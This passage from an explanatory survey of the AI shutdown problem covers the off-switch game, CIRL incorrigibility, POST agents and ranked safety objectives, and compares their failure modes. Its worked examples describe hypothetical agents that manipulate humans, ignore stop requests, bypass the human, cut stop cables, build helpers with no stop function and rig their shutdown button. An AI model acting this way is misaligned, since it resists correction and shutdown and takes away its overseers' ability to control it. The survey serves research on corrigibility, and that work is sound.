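Carey and Everitt justify requiring a policy to be obedient and ensure vigilance with a proof about non-obstruction. A policy is non-obstructive if it would still do at least as well as shutdown after the human's values and behaviour changed. They prove that this holds for every change that preserves vigilance if and only if the policy meets both requirements. A policy can produce good outcomes and still fail this test. In their example, an agent manipulates the human, works out what they really wanted, and then does the opposite of what they say. It shuts down whenever it should, but if the human's only wish were for the agent to obey, the same policy would average −1, compared with 0 for shutting down.

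### Uncertainty about human preferences

Another approach is to have the agent treat a stop request as evidence about what people want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalised this in 2017 as the off-switch game. As Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) describe the game in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, an AI assistant can take an action, shut itself down, or wait while a human decides whether to allow the action. Both get a payoff of u if the action goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't. Only the human knows u.

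Acting is worth E[u], and waiting is worth E[max(u, 0)] because a rational human allows the action only when it helps. Waiting is therefore never worse than acting or shutting down, and it is strictly better than both if u could be either positive or negative. For example, if nine in ten jobs are sound and worth 5, and one in ten is faulty and worth −20, acting is worth 2.5 on average and waiting is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

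The indifference designs hold H fixed so that the agent has no reason to influence it. In the off-switch game, the agent wants H to be accurate because it learns from H. The designer doesn't need to give the agent a false planning model, and a typed message can carry the same information as a button press. But the agent's response depends on its beliefs about human values and error.

Suppose the overseer judges each job correctly 95% of the time and asks the agent to stop. If the agent correctly believes that 10% of jobs are faulty, the request raises its estimate that this job is faulty to 68%. Continuing is then worth about −12, so it stops. If it wrongly believes that only 1% are faulty, the request raises its estimate to 16%. Continuing then appears to be worth about 1, so it ignores the request.

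Thorstad argues that a shutdown request should make an agent much more concerned about catastrophe, especially if people can express how serious their worry is. This helps in the example, where a second, independent warning would raise the mistaken agent's estimate to 78%, and it would stop. Thorstad thinks an agent would carry on after emphatic warnings only if it were badly confused or largely unconcerned about human preferences.

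*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a coding error could produce that confusion. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader framework in which an agent learns a human's values from their behaviour. In the paper's example, the agent can choose a safe option worth 1 or a risky option worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. In one case in ten, a programmer has written a plus sign instead of the minus.

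The faulty agent thinks the risky option is worth 2 or 54. Both values are higher than the safe option's 1 and shutdown's 0, so it takes the risky option whatever it learns about θ, and no number of requests will stop it. The 5% of cases in which the agent is faulty and θ is 1 lower the average result by 2.5, so no human strategy can make the average positive. Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same kind of failure.

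Hard-coding the agent to obey shutdown requests restores a positive average. The human orders the safe option, then orders a shutdown if the agent takes the risky one anyway. A correct agent earns 1 and a faulty one 0, for an average of 0.9. Carey therefore prefers safety that depends on one small verified module to safety that requires the whole prior and reward function to be right. But, as with a revocable credential, the faulty agent avoids the states where the shutdown command applies if it can, and the average becomes negative again.

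### When each side has private information

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant. Garber and colleagues let the human and the assistant each know something the other does not, and show that an assistant with a correct model and the same goals as the human may then bypass the off switch.

In their example, the assistant writes code to delete some files. The human knows whether their operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code is written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely:

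| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human can't tell which code they are approving. They block the code on version 1.0, where running it is worth −1 on average, and allow it on version 2.0, where running it is worth 2, so the overall average is 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs old code immediately and waits only with new code. Old code is then worth 1 on average, and new code is worth 2.5 because the human blocks it on version 1.0. This is the best joint strategy, with an overall average of 1.75, and the assistant bypasses the human half the time.

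One remedy is for the assistant to tell the human which code it has written. It could then always wait, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that can communicate everything it has observed never needs to bypass a rational human. They also prove, however, that limited communication, or giving the human more information, can make the assistant defer less. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes these results as directly relevant to overseeing systems more capable than their overseers. Such systems are likely to know things they can't fully explain.

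### No preference about when to stop

Thornley (2024) proves in *The Shutdown Problem* that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause one. A designer could try to make the agent exactly indifferent, but a small change can end the indifference. For example, if the agent values being stopped and continuing equally at 10, raising either value by 0.1 creates a preference. Thornley therefore distinguishes indifference from a preferential gap, where the agent also lacks a preference between two options, but slightly improving one option need not create a preference.

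In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to satisfy a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions that ends when the agent shuts down. The agent may prefer a good hour of work to a bad hour, but has no preference between one hour of work and two. Thornley proves that POST and some other conditions imply Neutrality+, under which the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is.

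Suppose disabling the button lowers the chance of a stop from 0.4 to 0.01. The agent compares its options separately for each length:

- if it finishes the job: 10 for working, 9 for disabling the button
- if someone stops it early: 0 for working, −1 for disabling the button

Disabling is worse by 1 in both cases, so the agent leaves the button alone. It can know the true probability of a stop, and it doesn't need to know whether the stop will come from a button, a message or a power cut.

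The agent still needs to represent correctly when its trajectory ends. If operators cut its network access but leave it running, the trajectory keeps its full length and earns nothing, so the agent again compares 7 for working with 9 for blocking the cut, and blocks it. It would also build the helper with no stop function, which earns 10.5 whether or not someone stops the agent itself. One reply is that an agent that copies itself would create equally neutral copies. The agent also wouldn't give up reward to hide a helper merely to avoid being stopped, so overseers would have a better chance of noticing the helper.

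Comparing options by length can also bring back the incentive to rig the button to press itself whenever the parts are faulty. Rigging lowers the score by 1, but it ensures that only jobs with sound parts finish, so finished jobs score a net 9 instead of 6.8. If the agent uses ordinary conditional expectations and weights the two lengths equally, it scores rigging at (9 − 1)/2 = 4 and not rigging at (6.8 + 0)/2 = 3.4, so it rigs the button.

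Thorstad describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents towards POST in simple grid worlds. The agents collected coins and could postpone shutdown by moving onto a particular square. The researchers measured how evenly an agent chose among trajectory lengths by

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(L=l) log₂ Pr(L=l),

where L is the length. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, and one that always chooses the same length scores 0. A separate measure, Usefulness, compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in the same time. The trained agents did nearly as well as possible on both.

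Thorstad objects that this measure misses a large loss. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run or 10 in a long one. A neutral agent chooses each length half the time and collects 5.5 coins on average, but it still gets a perfect Usefulness score because it collects every coin available at each length. An ordinary agent always chooses the long run and collects 10. The loss has no limit, because the long run could be worth any number of coins. Thorstad says that Cullen and colleagues recognise that Usefulness differs from everyday usefulness, and the design can be read as giving up some competence for safety. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely an ordinary agent is to resist shutdown when it matters.

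### Ranked objectives

An indifferent agent weighs stopping against its task, so the designer has to get the balance right. Ranking obedience to the shutdown instruction above the task removes the need for that balance. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that if evading a shutdown command is never to be permissible, evasion must be infinitely worse than any loss on the task. They use lexicographic utilities, under which the agent considers the task only when two options are equally good at obeying the shutdown instruction.

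Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, approximates such a ranking with five separate scores. In order of priority, they reward the agent for:

1. waiting for human approval
2. keeping the off switch as usable as it would be if the agent did nothing
3. saying only true things
4. avoiding large or irreversible effects
5. doing its task

The agent maximises the sum of αᵢUᵢ, where Uᵢ is the ith score and the weights αᵢ decrease from α₁ to α₅. The task score lies between −B and B, and c is the size of the smallest impact penalty that the design must enforce. The weights must satisfy

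α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅,
α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅,
α₄ > (2B/c)α₅.

Nayebi proves that, under Nayebi's design, an optimal agent in a one-step off-switch game always waits for approval, preserves the switch, tells the truth and avoids the impact penalty. Unlike the original off-switch game, this result doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about human preferences. To show that the agent's behavior also benefits people, Nayebi assumes Carey and Everitt's vigilance and caution conditions.

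Suppose B is 10, c is 0.5, and the weights are 120, 70, 60, 50 and 1. Disabling a working switch then subtracts 70, more than the agent could gain from any change in its task score. But the second score uses the agent's own prediction. The delivery cart doesn't know that a stop cable crosses its route, so it predicts no change to the switch and still cuts the cable.

Nayebi addresses mistakes with a bound. Let ε_model be the largest error in the agent's learned total score over all possible histories, and ε_ctrl the amount by which its planning falls short of the best policy. The probability that it acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step is at most

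(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model),

where the margins Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ measure by how much the weights satisfy the three conditions. With the weights above, the margins are 50, 50 and 5. If both errors are 0.1, the bound is 12%. If the model error is 1, on a total score that lies between −310 and 190, it is 98%. Larger safety weights widen the margins, but they also magnify any errors in the learned safety scores.

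The bound requires the error to be small in every history, not just on average. That includes the rare histories in which someone has covered the button or changed how it works, where the learned models described earlier are least reliable.

The extension to many steps needs even stronger assumptions. If γ is the weight the agent gives a reward one step later, every margin must exceed 2(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅)γ/(1 − γ). But Δ₃ is always less than α₄, and the sum in brackets always exceeds 4.5α₄, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 0.1. The theorem therefore covers only agents that care very little about the future. Nayebi doesn't present the framework as ready for current language models, but suggests using it to identify which quantities developers should learn to estimate.

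### The designs compared

In the table, "false counterfactual" means that the agent discovers that an assumption its designer built into its planning is false.

| Design | Wrong variable or proxy | Omitted channel | False counterfactual | Changed concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External halt | Works without a stop variable | Fails if engineers overlook an account or copy | Uses none | Works while the controls still cover the agent |
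| Authenticated request | Excludes most false senders, but not misunderstandings | No protection | Uses none | The key stays the same, but "stop" may change meaning |
| Time limit | Works without a stop variable | Limits how long the harm can last | Uses none | Unaffected if a separate clock enforces it |
| Ceiling on expected reward | Works without a stop variable | Fails if the model misses a source of power | Works while planning keeps the assumption | Fails if the reward estimate loses its meaning |
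| Constrained optimisation | Fails if the request or shutdown is wrongly defined | Covers only influence that the model includes | Plans with the true chance of a stop | Needs new definitions of shutdown and human utility |
| Uncertainty about preferences | Fails if the agent misreads who is asking or why | Can learn from any request it recognises | Uses none | Fails if the agent can no longer represent what people value |
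| POST | Needs the end of the run, not the signal | Covers stops that end the run, but not other losses | Ignores the chance of a stop without denying it | Fails if "the end of the run" becomes ambiguous |
| Ranked objectives | Protects whichever switch the designer specified | The impact penalty may cover some other routes | Needs a correct prediction of what doing nothing would lead to | Error can exceed what the bound allows |
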